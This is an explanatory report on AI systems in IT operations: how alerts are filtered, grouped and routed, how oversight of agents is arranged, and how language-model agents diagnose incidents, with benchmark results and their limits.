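# Overseeing AIOps and Virtual Agents in IT Operations

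## What AIOps systems and virtual agents do in IT operations

IT operations is the work of keeping an organisation's computer services running, such as its website, payment system, email and staff login accounts. Two kinds of AI now help with this work. An AIOps system (short for "artificial intelligence for IT operations") is software that applies machine learning or language models to data generated by machines to detect, sort, diagnose or repair faults in IT services. A virtual agent is a conversational assistant that answers IT questions typed by users and may carry out their requests, such as password resets.

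### The work and the people who do it

Monitoring tools collect data from every part of a service. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in a survey of language models in AIOps, sort the data into metrics (numbers such as processor load or network delay), logs (records of events such as error messages) and traces (the path of one request through the programs that serve it). When a measurement or log looks abnormal, the tool sends an alert. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a book chapter from 2016, distinguishes pages, which interrupt an engineer at once, from tickets, which wait in a queue. It advises paging people only for urgent problems they can act on, because engineers who get too many pages start to skim or ignore them.

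Alerts go to the on-call engineer, who takes a turn at being reachable day or night. Google's *Being On-Call*, from the same book, gives typical response times of five minutes for a service that users touch directly and thirty for less urgent systems. These times are short because a service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. An incident is a period in which a service fails, or credibly threatens to fail, its agreed level. Google found that dealing with one, follow-up included, took six hours on average, so it set a limit of two per twelve-hour shift. These are old figures from one unusually well-staffed company, but they give an idea of the time AIOps is supposed to save, which is minutes at the start of an incident and hours after it.

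The rest of the organisation contacts IT through the service desk. Under ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services, the desk is the "single point of contact" for all users (PeopleCert, *ITIL® 4 Practitioner*). Users bring it problems and requests, and Mathenge and Hall write in *Service Desk in ITIL 4* that staff should acknowledge each one, classify it, assign it an owner and act on it. A ticket records each problem or request and how staff handle it.

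A new version of a program or a new setting can break a working service, so organisations commonly have a second person review a change before it goes live. At Google, on-call engineers also vet some of these changes.

### A faulty release, from first alert to repair

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) works through an ordinary fault. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache, a store of data held ready for reuse, and never discards any. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free space. Payments slow down, and the checkout service resends its requests when it gets no response. The repeated requests add traffic and slow everything further, until the service misses its service-level objective, its owners' target for speed or availability.

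The alert that now reaches the on-call engineer describes a symptom. The impact is the orders that customers abandon, and the root cause is the release. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition an operator could have acted on in the chain leading to an incident. Google defined it slightly differently in 2016, as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the incident won't happen again in the same way. A missing test that let the release through would also count under Google's definition.

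Zhao and colleagues divide incident handling into six stages, each with its own product. The last column shows how each stage applies to the payment fault.

| Stage | What it produces | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A finding that the service is behaving abnormally, since when and how badly | Payment calls are slow and getting slower |
| Triage | Related alerts in one group, with a failure type, a severity and an owner | Payment and checkout alerts form one severe incident for the payments team |
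| Localise | A ranked list of places where the cause may lie | The payment service and its latest release rank above checkout |
| Diagnose | An explanation of the mechanism, with evidence and stated uncertainty | The cache never empties, so memory fills and the program stalls |
| Mitigate | A plan, action or escalation that restores the service | A rollback, which returns the service to its state before the change |
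| Learn | A runbook (a procedure for a known problem), test, monitor or updated review | A test that catches runaway memory use before release |

A system can do one stage well and still pass bad input to the next. If triage files the checkout alerts as a separate incident, the checkout team may spend an hour on a service that is only affected by a fault in another service. The stages also don't always run in the table's order. Engineers often mitigate an incident before they know its cause. For example, restarting the payment service may restore its speed for a while without removing the fault. The rollback removes the fault, but Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable length.

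AI can be used at every one of these stages. *AI in SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for this line of work), by Malesevic and Heiser, describes models that raise an alert when a service departs from its normal behaviour, without needing a fixed threshold, and an agent that groups the alerts and adds context. A longer white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, also titled *AI in SRE*, puts the time allowed for adding context at about two minutes. Before an engineer sees the alert, the software searches monitoring data, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, all with read-only access, and attaches what it finds.

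*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) follows a simulated outage from the first alert to the final review. Gemini CLI lets an engineer direct a language model from the command line. The model gathered the incident's details and logs, then proposed a restart, chosen from a closed set of standard remedies. The engineer read the plan, thought it looked solid and approved it, but the restart failed. The model then found that neighbouring jobs were healthy, which suggested that the fault was in this program or its settings rather than the shared infrastructure. Once the engineer had directed it to the source code, it took under two minutes to find a logic error in a recent configuration change. It drafted a correction, which the engineer still had to review, approve and submit. Afterwards it wrote up the incident, filed follow-up tasks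 and assigned them to people. Filing and assigning tasks are easy to overlook as write actions, meaning actions that change a running service, a setting, an account or a record.

Google makes the tool and staged the outage, so the demonstration can't show how often the method works. The failed restart is the useful part, because it shows that a reasonable plan can fail even after an expert has read it and agreed to it.

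### A locked account, from question to resolution

An employee comes back from holiday and mistypes her password until the system locks her out. At a traditional service desk, she phones or opens a ticket, and a staff member confirms who she is, unlocks the account and closes the ticket.

IBM's *AI service desk* describes a virtual agent that receives requests by chat, email or web portal, works out what the user wants, and assigns a category and a priority. For a common problem, it can reply with instructions from the organisation's knowledge base or trigger a password reset in another system. If the request needs a person, the agent hands the conversation and its context to staff. Atlassian's *What is a virtual agent?* describes much the same design, with the full conversation attached to the hand-off. Both companies sell such products, and their accounts describe how the products are meant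 to work.

The difference between explaining a reset and performing one matters more than either vendor acknowledges. Instructions don't change the employee's account, but a reset is a write action that gives control of the account to whoever is in the chat. IBM adds that the system can complete a reset "without creating a ticket". This is quick, but it leaves the service desk with no ticket to review later, so the department should keep a log elsewhere.

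A locked account can also be a sign of a wider problem. Failed logins across many accounts can mean that somebody is guessing passwords, and in IBM's example the system sends that pattern to the security team. If two hundred people can't log in at once, the login service may be down. Their complaints then belong in a single incident and concern the same fault as the engineer's alert. Google built Detectr on this idea. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it clusters complaints from support channels, forums and social media to find outages that ordinary monitoring missed.

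### From self-managing computers to agents

In the early 2000s, IBM researchers proposed "autonomic computing," in which machines would manage themselves through a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution that draws on shared knowledge. Zhao and colleagues see today's operational agents as an extension of that loop.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the market research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps in 2016. That year, Google wrote that it avoided "magic" monitoring systems that try to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically, and preferred rules simple enough for the whole team to understand. Google has since accepted learned thresholds, with reservations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues concede that unusual readings in a noisy system often don't matter to users, because the launch of a new feature can look like a failure.

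The earlier AIOps models returned a score or a label that an engineer had to interpret. Later ones added a map of service dependencies and got better at finding the faulty component. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers had to tune each of these models to a particular system and retrain it as the system changed, and each model usually did only one task. Language models could ease all three problems because they can read unstructured logs and switch between tasks without a new model for each. Research on them in AIOps surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to *What is AI SRE?*, a guide by the vendor Rootly, Gartner had published its first market guide to AI tools for site reliability engineering by January 2026.

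The newest systems differ from fixed pipelines in choosing their own next step. A pipeline follows the same path for every incident, while an agent uses the evidence so far to decide whether to run another query or test, take an action, or stop and call for help. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit goal, a lasting record of its hypotheses, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. In the payment incident, a pipeline would stop after scoring the metrics and ranking the suspects, but an agent might request the list of recent releases if two suspects remained.

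An agent's authority level is what it may do without a new human decision. The organisation sets this level, and it stays the same however well the agent chooses its queries, even though more evidence can make its diagnosis more certain. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised, six ran their own read-only investigations, and two could make changes.

Chatbots developed in a similar way. A basic chatbot follows a fixed script and can do little for a user whose problem the script doesn't cover. Virtual agents added language processing, so they could recognise the same request in different wordings and answer from a knowledge base. IBM describes more advanced versions that compose their replies with generative AI, carry out multi-step tasks and adapt to the results.

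### Approving, watching and answering for the result

An organisation that lets software act has to decide how people will oversee it. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before acting, as Gemini CLI did before the restart. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Google uses both arrangements for AI Operator, the agent that responds first to alerts. An engineer must accept its proposals for critical operations, but it acts on its own in minor incidents. Staff can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent's actions in progress.

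Both arrangements have drawbacks. Waiting for approval uses up part of an allowance of only 13 minutes a quarter. Approval also helps only if the person reviews the recommendation carefully, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. A person on the loop may notice a problem only after the damage is done, or may not be watching at all. When an agent acts without approval under Google's scheme, people are "often notified", Papapanagiotou and colleagues write, so some actions may go unreported. Those actions would have no human on the loop, even if the policy says they do.

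The person responsible for a task does the work, while the person accountable for it answers for the result. IT departments often record both in a RACI matrix, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. O'Reilly's *The Service Desk Handbook* includes such matrices among a service desk's documents. In the payment incident, the on-call engineer is responsible for the rollback, while the head of payments may be accountable for getting the service back. An AI agent can take over the engineer's task but not the accountability, because it has no budget or job to lose over an outage, as a manager does.

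Carlesso and Medrano Llamas argue that a forced confirmation step maintains "human accountability". The step records who approved an action, but it doesn't establish who decided to give the agent the restart tool or who would remove the tool after a month of poor results. An organisation also needs an accountable owner, a named person who answers for the AI system's permissions, results and continued use.

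How much checking the organisation must arrange depends on who receives the output. An AIOps system's diagnosis goes mostly to a trained engineer with graphs and logs at hand, and the context that Google's software adds to an alert comes with links to the source data. The employee with the locked account has no such evidence. If the virtual agent tells her to change a setting, she can see whether she gets back in, but not whether the instruction was out of date or weakened the protection on her account. Atlassian describes a virtual agent that passes on whatever it can't resolve, but somebody has to notice that the answer was bad, and a fluent wrong answer gives little sign of this to her or the software. Engineers will catch some of an AIOps system's errors in their ordinary work, but the IT department can't count on employees to catch a virtual agent's errors, so it has to check the answers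 itself.

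## How alerts are filtered, grouped and routed, and how real incidents are missed

The faulty payment release set off alerts in two services. At a large company, those alerts would arrive among thousands that don't point to a real problem. For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a big internet company. Over 70% of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day, and some produced tens of thousands a day without failing. Engineers would soon skim or ignore so many alerts (alert fatigue), so software discards most of them before the on-call engineer sees them. If it discards a real one, she sees nothing that would make her question the decision.

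### From raw data to an assigned incident

Monitoring tools first collect metrics, logs and traces and check them against alert rules. Yu and colleagues describe a common format in which a rule contains a query that selects the data, a condition such as processor use above 80%, a schedule (how often to check, and how long the condition must last) and notes for whoever responds. Engineers usually write these rules by hand. According to *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024), developers at the time set up monitors by trial and error, guided by their team's unwritten knowledge. Every later step depends on these rules, because filtering can't recover an alert that never fired.

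Normalisation puts alerts from different tools into the same fields, such as time, service, region and severity. Log messages must also be parsed, which Zhang and colleagues describe as splitting each message into a fixed template and the parts that vary. The software can then count "Payment 8841 timed out" and "Payment 8842 timed out" as two cases of one template.

Next, the software removes duplicate alerts. This is easy when one rule fires every minute for the same fault, and harder when engineers have written overlapping rules. Yu and colleagues found two rules that both checked whether a program was running, and each had its own alert. One system had 59,607 rules.

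Suppression also withholds alerts that look like noise. Some noise is persistent, because an engineer set a threshold so low that normal variation crosses it. Other noise is periodic. Yu and colleagues give the example of a server that sets off a burst of alerts when it restarts every night. A person can write a rule to silence such alerts, or a model can learn to recognise them.

Correlation then groups the remaining alerts that probably share a cause. The software can group them by time (two alerts often appear together), text (they use similar words) or service dependency (the checkout service calls the payment service). Any of these clues can mislead. Two unrelated faults may start in the same minute, and one fault may produce alerts with hardly a word in common. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that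 began with low voltage on a storage drive. Disk operations stalled, a storage process failed, and the monitors reported first an unhealthy node and then an abnormal cluster. Finally, applications lost connections to their data store. An engineer who knew only the applications would have had little reason to link the lost connections to a voltage reading.

The last two steps give each group of alerts a severity and an owner. Severity should reflect the harm to users, but it often comes from a label an engineer attached to the alert rule long before the incident. Routing sends the incident to the team that the software predicts will fix it.

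### How COLA groups alerts

The review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025) traces alert grouping from graph-based and statistical methods, through deep learning on the wording and behaviour of alerts, to language models. COLA (Kuang et al., 2024) uses statistics to decide whether two alerts belong together when the answer is clear, and uses a slower language model only for the ambiguous pairs.

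COLA first separates alerts by region, because the cloud provider's regions run independently. It then sorts them into ten-minute windows. Each window overlaps the next by half, so an incident near a boundary still falls within one window.

COLA then measures how often two alerts occur together. Suppose that in past data the payment alert appeared in 20 windows, the checkout alert in 25, and both in 18. Given a payment alert, the chance of a checkout alert was 18/20, or 0.9. In the other direction, it was 18/25, or 0.72. COLA keeps the larger number, 0.9.

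A routine notice that fires in every window would score 1 on this measure with every other alert. COLA removes such pairs using a second score, the number of windows that contain both alerts divided by the number that contain either. The payment and checkout alerts score 18/27, or 0.67. A routine notice that fired in all 1,000 windows would share 20 of them with the payment alert and score 20/1,000, or 0.02, so COLA would drop the pair.

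The other measure is the distance between services. From past failures, COLA builds a map with an arrow from one service to another wherever an alert in the first came before a related alert in the second. It follows random paths through the map, and a small neural network learns from those paths to give alerts that lie close together similar coordinates. COLA rescales the distance between two alerts to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with the timing:

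score = larger timing probability − 3.5 × distance

Kuang and colleagues chose 3.5 because it worked best on their data. If payment and checkout are 0.1 apart, the score is 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, which is positive, so COLA joins the alerts without further analysis. At a distance of 0.3, the score is −0.15, and COLA sends the pair to the language model. Since the timing probability can't exceed 1, any pair more than about 0.29 apart goes to the language model, however often the two alerts coincide.

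The language model works from the provider's runbooks. Each type of alert has its own runbook, three or four pages long, which lists possible causes, effects and remedies. The model first summarises the runbooks for both alerts, because long inputs made models of that time less reliable. It then uses the summaries to judge whether the alerts have the same root cause. Kuang and colleagues tried teaching the model about the provider's systems in two ways, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and by fine-tuning it (training it further) on alerts that people had already labelled.

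COLA was developed on alerts from January to May 2023 and tested on alerts from June. Precision is the share of alert pairs joined by COLA that belonged together. Recall is the share of alert pairs belonging together that COLA joined. The F1-score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is high only if both are high.

| Version | F1-score, range over three datasets |
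|---|---|
| Full COLA, with fine-tuning | 0.90–0.93 |
| Full COLA without the service map | 0.86–0.88 |
| COLA with examples instead of fine-tuning | 0.65–0.67 |
| Best earlier method | 0.63–0.66 |
| COLA without the language model | 0.61–0.64 |
| COLA without timing | 0.55–0.56 |

A language model given only examples barely improved on the older methods, and almost all the gain came from fine-tuning. An organisation without thousands of up-to-date runbooks and a stock of labelled alerts couldn't have copied the result in 2024. Kuang and colleagues attribute part of the weak result from examples alone to the small size of their model, so a current model might do much better. The service map added little because it came from past failures. It left out new services and gave rare connections the same weight as common ones.

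COLA was also slow, taking 7.4 seconds per pair of alerts on average. A burst of 100 alerts contains 4,950 pairs, which would take about ten hours to process one after another. The provider still ran it for four months, and engineers liked seeing an explanation for each link. Kuang and colleagues give no figures for how many incidents were resolved faster or missed. Their scores measure how well COLA groups the alerts it receives, so a system could score perfectly even if an earlier filter had discarded an important alert.

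### Sending the incident to the right team

An incident often shows up in a service that isn't at fault. Microsoft Azure's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes this problem at a company with hundreds of services, where almost no one can know them all. Incidents pass from team to team, and each transfer takes time.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe COMET, a system meant to shorten incident triage, in *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage*. They built it because fixed routing rules need constant updates and text classifiers struggle with long, noisy incident records. COMET removes the less important log lines, then has a language model pick out keywords using knowledge about the services. It ran on several Microsoft cloud services for more than six months, and Wang and colleagues report better accuracy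 and faster mitigation.

Triangle, which Azure put into production in mid-2024, gives each team an AI agent. The agent compares a new incident with the team's past incidents and troubleshooting guides, then accepts or rejects it for the team. If it accepts the incident, an engineer reviews the incident and the agent's reasons. If it rejects the incident, it can return it to the previous team, pass it to a team that the guides suggest, or leave it in the queue for an engineer. A second layer finds likely teams for an incident and consults their agents until one accepts.

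By January 2025, six teams were using their own agents. Microsoft Azure reports 90% accuracy and, for one team, a 38% fall in the time to mitigate incidents. These are the company's own figures, and that team may well be the one that gained most. When an agent wrongly accepts an incident, an engineer sees it and can correct the mistake, but a wrong rejection can send the incident to another team without anyone having looked at it, causing the delay that Triangle is supposed to prevent.

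### What a filter's scores can hide

AlertGuardian is an example of a newer filter. It adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and uses a small model to learn which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. Alerts that fire almost constantly coincide with it most often, so the filter treats them as noise. A language model would be too slow and expensive for the full volume of alerts, so it reviews only those that remain. If it classifies them as needing no action, the system notifies nobody. The paper calls this stage summarisation, but it also suppresses alerts.

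Alert reduction is the share of incoming alerts that are removed. On one gaming platform, AlertGuardian cut 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000, a reduction of 95%. A filter's precision is the share of the alerts shown to staff that are real, and its recall is the share of real alerts that staff see. For critical alerts on that platform, Yu and colleagues report an F1-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92. They identified the critical alerts from incident reports. A filter with that score could miss 1% of critical alerts (recall 0.99, precision 0.86) or about 14% (recall 0.86, precision 0.99).

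In a hypothetical example, a team receives 10,000 alerts in a day, of which 20 are real. Its filter keeps 95% of the real alerts and drops 98% of the noise.

| | Shown to staff | Suppressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Noise | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | 219 | 9,781 | 10,000 |

The filter reduces the alerts staff have to read from 10,000 a day to 219, a cut of nearly 98%. Its recall is 95%, which means it loses one real alert a day. Its precision is under 9%, so more than ten of every eleven alerts staff read are still noise. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not a useful measure here, because a filter that suppressed every alert would score 99.8%, higher than this filter's 98%.

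Reading a random sample of the suppressed alerts can expose a badly broken filter, but it is unlikely to catch the one real alert that the filter in this example loses each day. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 suppressed alerts and finds no real ones. If 1% of suppressed alerts were real, a sample of that size would still come up clean about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the reviewer can rule out only rates above about 1%. With 9,781 suppressed alerts a day, 1% is nearly 100 alerts, five times the total number of real alerts in the example. To lower that limit to one a day, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 suppressed alerts, three full days' worth, without finding a real one. A sample of 300 from a single day has only a 3% chance of including the lost alert.

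How much a lost alert matters depends on the incident that caused it. A big failure may produce hundreds of alerts, and losing a few makes no difference. An F1-score of 0.92 requires a precision of at least 0.85, so at least about 12,800 of the 15,000 alerts left on the gaming platform each day must have been critical. At the rate of about 15 incidents a day in the paper's gaming dataset, each incident would account for hundreds of those critical alerts. An incident that raises only one alert is much easier to miss. Teams should therefore count how many incidents lost all their alerts, which AlertGuardian's scores don't show.

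Detection delay, the time from the start of an incident to its detection, needs its own measurement. *Inside Azure AIOps 02 Incident Management* (2024), a blog post on Azure's methods, measures "mean time to mitigate" from the moment a person or system detects the incident. If a filter hides an outage for an hour, the metric leaves out that hour, even though the outage affected customers and a legal reporting deadline may be closer. Yu and colleagues report that average recovery time on the gaming platform fell from 156 minutes to 21. They don't compare it with a similar platform that didn't change, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the fall.

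Point adjustment, a convention in research on detectors that read metrics minute by minute, can also inflate their scores. It counts every minute of an outage as detected if the detector flags any of them. A detector that first flags a 100-minute outage in the 95th minute is therefore credited with all 100 minutes. A program that flags 2% of all minutes at random has an 87% chance of flagging at least one minute of a 100-minute outage, so its recall on such outages would average 87%, compared with 2% without the adjustment. Before relying on a detector's published score, a buyer should ask how many separate incidents it caught, how late it caught each one, and how many false alarms it raised in a normal week.

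### How real incidents slip through, and what catches them

Automatic detection misses some severe incidents. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. Alerts caught 115 before customers reported them and missed 41. In 75 of the 156, staff only had to confirm that no repair was necessary, and alerts had caught 61 of those. Of the other 81, which needed a repair or some other action, alerts missed 27, or a third.

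Monitors seem especially likely to miss incidents in new services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many used monitors designed for other kinds of software, which could miss a service that responded quickly but with nonsensical output. Both studies include incidents that triggered no alert, so alert suppression explains only some of the missed incidents.

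Suppression rules can hide real incidents when they cover too much or last too long. For example, an engineer might silence all alerts from a server between 2 and 3 a.m. because it restarts every night. If a disk fails at 2:30 a.m. months later, the rule hides that alert too. A narrower rule would silence only the restart alert, and only if the server came back within ten minutes. Rules also stay in place after they are no longer needed. Yu and colleagues found that their company often treated an alert rule as valid indefinitely, because engineers were too busy with live incidents to revise it. A rule that hides alerts is even easier to forget. Each suppression rule should therefore have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, after which the alerts return unless the owner renews the rule. Some unnecessary alerts will come back, but engineers will notice them.

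Learned filters have a similar problem. If a real fault goes unrepaired and triggers an alert every minute for a week, a method like AlertGuardian's may learn to treat the alert as noise.

AlertGuardian also has a useful control on changes to noisy alert rules. Language-model agents propose the changes, and the software replays each one on past alerts and rejects any that would have hidden a critical alert. Engineers then make the final decision, and they accepted only 375 of 1,174 proposals. They accepted about 81% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules but only 30 of the 285 that added conditions on timing, such as silencing a daily spike, even though all 285 had passed the replay. Replaying past alerts can't show whether a rule would hide a future failure, and the engineers apparently didn't consider passing the replay sufficient.

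Some alerts should never be suppressed, but existing severity labels are a poor way to choose them. When Yu and colleagues tried keeping only the alerts with high severity labels, about 15% remained, which would be some 45,000 a day on the gaming platform. A workable exemption covers a short list of consequences, such as failed payments, failed logins or loss of data, and someone senior should have to approve additions.

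Software changes can hide incidents. A release might replace "timed out" with "deadline exceeded" in its log messages. The old template no longer matches, so the count of timeouts falls to zero and the service looks healthier. Even a change this small may require retraining a model. Maps of service dependencies also go out of date, and Zhao and colleagues point out that methods for ranking suspect services assume the map is current. Teams can watch for a sudden rise in log lines that match no template. They can also send harmless test alerts through the whole pipeline after each release and at random times in between. If one doesn't reach the on-call engineer's phone within a few minutes, something is broken. Test alerts have to resemble the service's ordinary alerts, because a filter might let through anything containing the word "test".

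**Wrong merging.** Between 8% and 11% of the pairs that COLA joined didn't belong together. If the software adds a login failure to the group for the payment incident, the payments team may overlook it in a long list of alerts. The group should take the severity of its most severe alert, and the software should page someone again when an alert arrives from a service that wasn't involved before. Engineers also need a quick way to split a group.

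A correct alert doesn't help if it goes to a team that can't fix the fault. An escalation rule can catch this even when the right team is unknown. If nobody accepts a severe incident within, say, ten minutes, or if it changes teams twice, the rule sends it to a duty manager with the authority to assign it.

**Missing data can hide an outage.** A payment service that has crashed completely stops sending data, so it reports no errors. Zhang and colleagues describe data loss as common and note that a gap doesn't necessarily mean a fault, so some programs fill gaps with estimated values. This usually helps a detector, but it could also hide an outage behind plausible numbers. Dashboards should show "no data" as a separate state, and a service that normally reports every minute should set off an alert when it stops. Low traffic can also hide a fault, because a service with few requests may never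 produce enough errors to cross a threshold. Ranganathan and colleagues list both missing data and low traffic among the causes of late detection.

An alarm outside the AI system can catch many of these failures. A small program on separate infrastructure could attempt a payment every minute and, after three failures in a row, phone the on-call engineer directly. It must not share data collection, the filter or the paging service with the main system, or one fault could silence both. It should also stay simple enough that nobody wants to add a model to it. The program tests only a few actions chosen in advance, so it can't replace the rest of the monitoring.

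Users find some of the other failures, and the team can use their reports to check the filter. After every incident that a user reports first, someone should search the suppressed alerts from that service and the services it depends on, starting well before the report. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, this would have meant at most 41 searches in three months, far less work than reading 300 random alerts a day. If the search finds an alert for the incident, the team has to repair the filter and can add the case to the past alerts it uses to test future rules. Otherwise, the team needs a new monitor.

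## How AI agents diagnose the cause of an incident, and how often they are wrong

Once the payment incident reaches the payments team, they have to find out why payments are slow. The cause is a faulty release that should be rolled back, but a wrong diagnosis can send engineers to the database for an hour while customers keep abandoning orders. AI agents can do much of this investigation on their own, but in published tests they have fully solved from less than 4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

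### The investigation loop

An agent starts from the alert, lists possible causes, runs a query that could help distinguish them, reads the result and revises the list. It repeats this until it can name a cause or has to ask for help. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes an early agent built on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Such an agent doesn't plan the whole investigation in advance, so it can change direction after an unexpected result.

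In the payment incident, an agent might begin with three hypotheses: a surge in customers, a slow database and a faulty release. Metrics show a rise in requests, which seems to support the surge. Traces then show that many of these requests are repeats of ones that got no answer, so the slowness is causing the extra traffic. The database is responding normally. The record of recent changes shows that a new payment release went live about half an hour before the first alert, and memory use has climbed ever since. The agent could then check memory use on the servers that still run the old release. If it is flat there, the new release is probably at fault.

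*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same approach for a service that slows down after a release. The agent looks up recent changes and the service's owner, then runs a few queries chosen to tell the possible causes apart.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. An agent can reasonably stop when one cause explains the evidence much better than the others. If it runs out of time, or no remaining query is likely to identify the cause, it should pass its open hypotheses to an engineer. The whole loop needs only read access. Whether the agent may then carry out the rollback is a separate decision about its authority level.

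Half an hour of monitoring data can fill about two gigabytes, far more than a language model can read at once. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the work between two agents. A controller decides what to look for, and an executor writes and runs a short program to find it, then reports back. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in 1,675 runs with five models. An average run took 11 steps and about 22 minutes, and cost 83 cents. The cost is trivial, but 22 minutes is longer than the total downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows in a quarter.

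### What pipelines and causal graphs assume

A fixed pipeline typically scores each measurement and then ranks the services. It is fast and repeatable, but an unusual fault may need a step it lacks. The ranking can also mislead because, as Zhao and colleagues note, repeated requests and queues can make a downstream service look worse than the one where the problem started.

Causal-graph methods are meant to address this. A causal graph is a map with an arrow from each component to the components it affects. Some methods start with a known map and trace the changes back along its arrows, according to *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*. Others work without a map and look for the component whose own behaviour changed. In the payment incident, checkout reacts to slow payment replies just as it did last month, but the payment service is now slow to handle requests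 that it used to handle easily, so the fault is probably in the payment service.

Algorithms can also learn the map from monitoring data. One, Granger causality, checks whether past readings of one measurement help to predict another. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried four such algorithms on failures in an online market. A simple rule that picked the most extreme readings was more likely than any of the four to include the faulty component in its top three. Each failure had only about 30 readings per measurement, taken a minute apart. A fault that spreads from one service to another in seconds shows up in both at the same reading, so the algorithm can't determine which was affected first.

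Causal methods may still work well for a company with an accurate service map or more frequent readings. Bilal and colleagues want agents to complement these methods, which they point out are cheaper to run and easier to interpret than language models.

| Method | How it looks for the cause | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Scores measurements and ranks services | The same steps suit every fault |
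| Known causal graph | Traces changes back from the symptom | The map is complete and current |
| Learned causal graph | Infers the arrows from past readings | There are enough readings, close enough together |
| Agent | Chooses each query in light of earlier results | The model reads results correctly and knows when to stop |

Some designs combine a pipeline with a language model. In *EviRCA* (2026), a conventional program finds the abnormal readings, and the model reasons about them only at the end. The paper describes free exploration of raw data as costly and unstable. However, extracting the evidence first doesn't guarantee better answers. Without extra rules, a similar system built by Gopal and Krishnan solved 79 of the 335 failures in the OpenRCA test, while an agent that explored the raw data with the same model, GPT-5.2, solved 74.

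### Results on OpenRCA

OpenRCA is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Xu and colleagues took its 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, along with 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. Three engineers checked whether the data for the failures pointed to the recorded cause and removed those where it didn't.

For each failure, the agent receives a half-hour window and the number of causes to find. It has to name one or more of three things: the faulty component, the time the fault began and the reason. The prompt lists every possible component and reason, which is more help than an on-call engineer gets, but the agent scores zero for the whole case if it gets a single element wrong.

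The best early result, 11.34%, came from Claude 3.5 working through the controller and executor. The best newer scores are higher, but they come from different teams and set-ups. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* leaderboard accepts accuracy figures that entrants measured themselves. LLM Stats, a site that collects model scores, lists a self-reported 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows, as the strongest previously published system. The table pools Gopal and Krishnan's figures for the three services into one score per system.

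| System and model | Failures fully solved |
|---|---|
| Original agent, Claude 3.5 (Xu and colleagues) | 11.3% |
| Original agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (Kim and colleagues) | 3.9% |
| Original agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kim and colleagues) | 12.5% |
| Original agent, GPT-5.2 (Gopal and Krishnan) | 22% |
| RCAFlow, DeepSeek-V3, without its knowledge base | 12% |
| RCAFlow, DeepSeek-V3, with its knowledge base | 39% |
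| Claude Opus 4.6 (self-reported) | 34.9% |

Switching the original agent from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.2 nearly doubled its score. Giving RCAFlow written knowledge about faults more than tripled its score. A company may therefore improve diagnoses as much by recording what its engineers know as by buying a newer model.

Combined scores hide large differences in performance between services. With GPT-5.2, the original agent solved 29% of the telecom failures but only 14% of those in the online market. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that engineers often choose the method with the best combined score, even though another may do better on their kind of system.

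It is also unclear how closely these failures resemble ordinary outages. Xu and colleagues describe them as failures from real-world systems, but Gopal and Krishnan call them injected, meaning someone caused them on purpose. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from such offline tests as good for comparing methods but not enough to show how a method handles faults that arise on their own.

### Newer models and other tests

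Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) covers 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The agent gets a snapshot of alerts, logs, metrics, traces and settings, and must list the items that caused the incident. In one case, users got errors from a website's front end because a network rule blocked all traffic to it.

The scoring penalises both missed causes and extra guesses. A list that omits any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed items that are true causes, so naming the right network rule and one service that wasn't a cause scores 50%. An average of 47% doesn't mean the agent solved 47% of the incidents.

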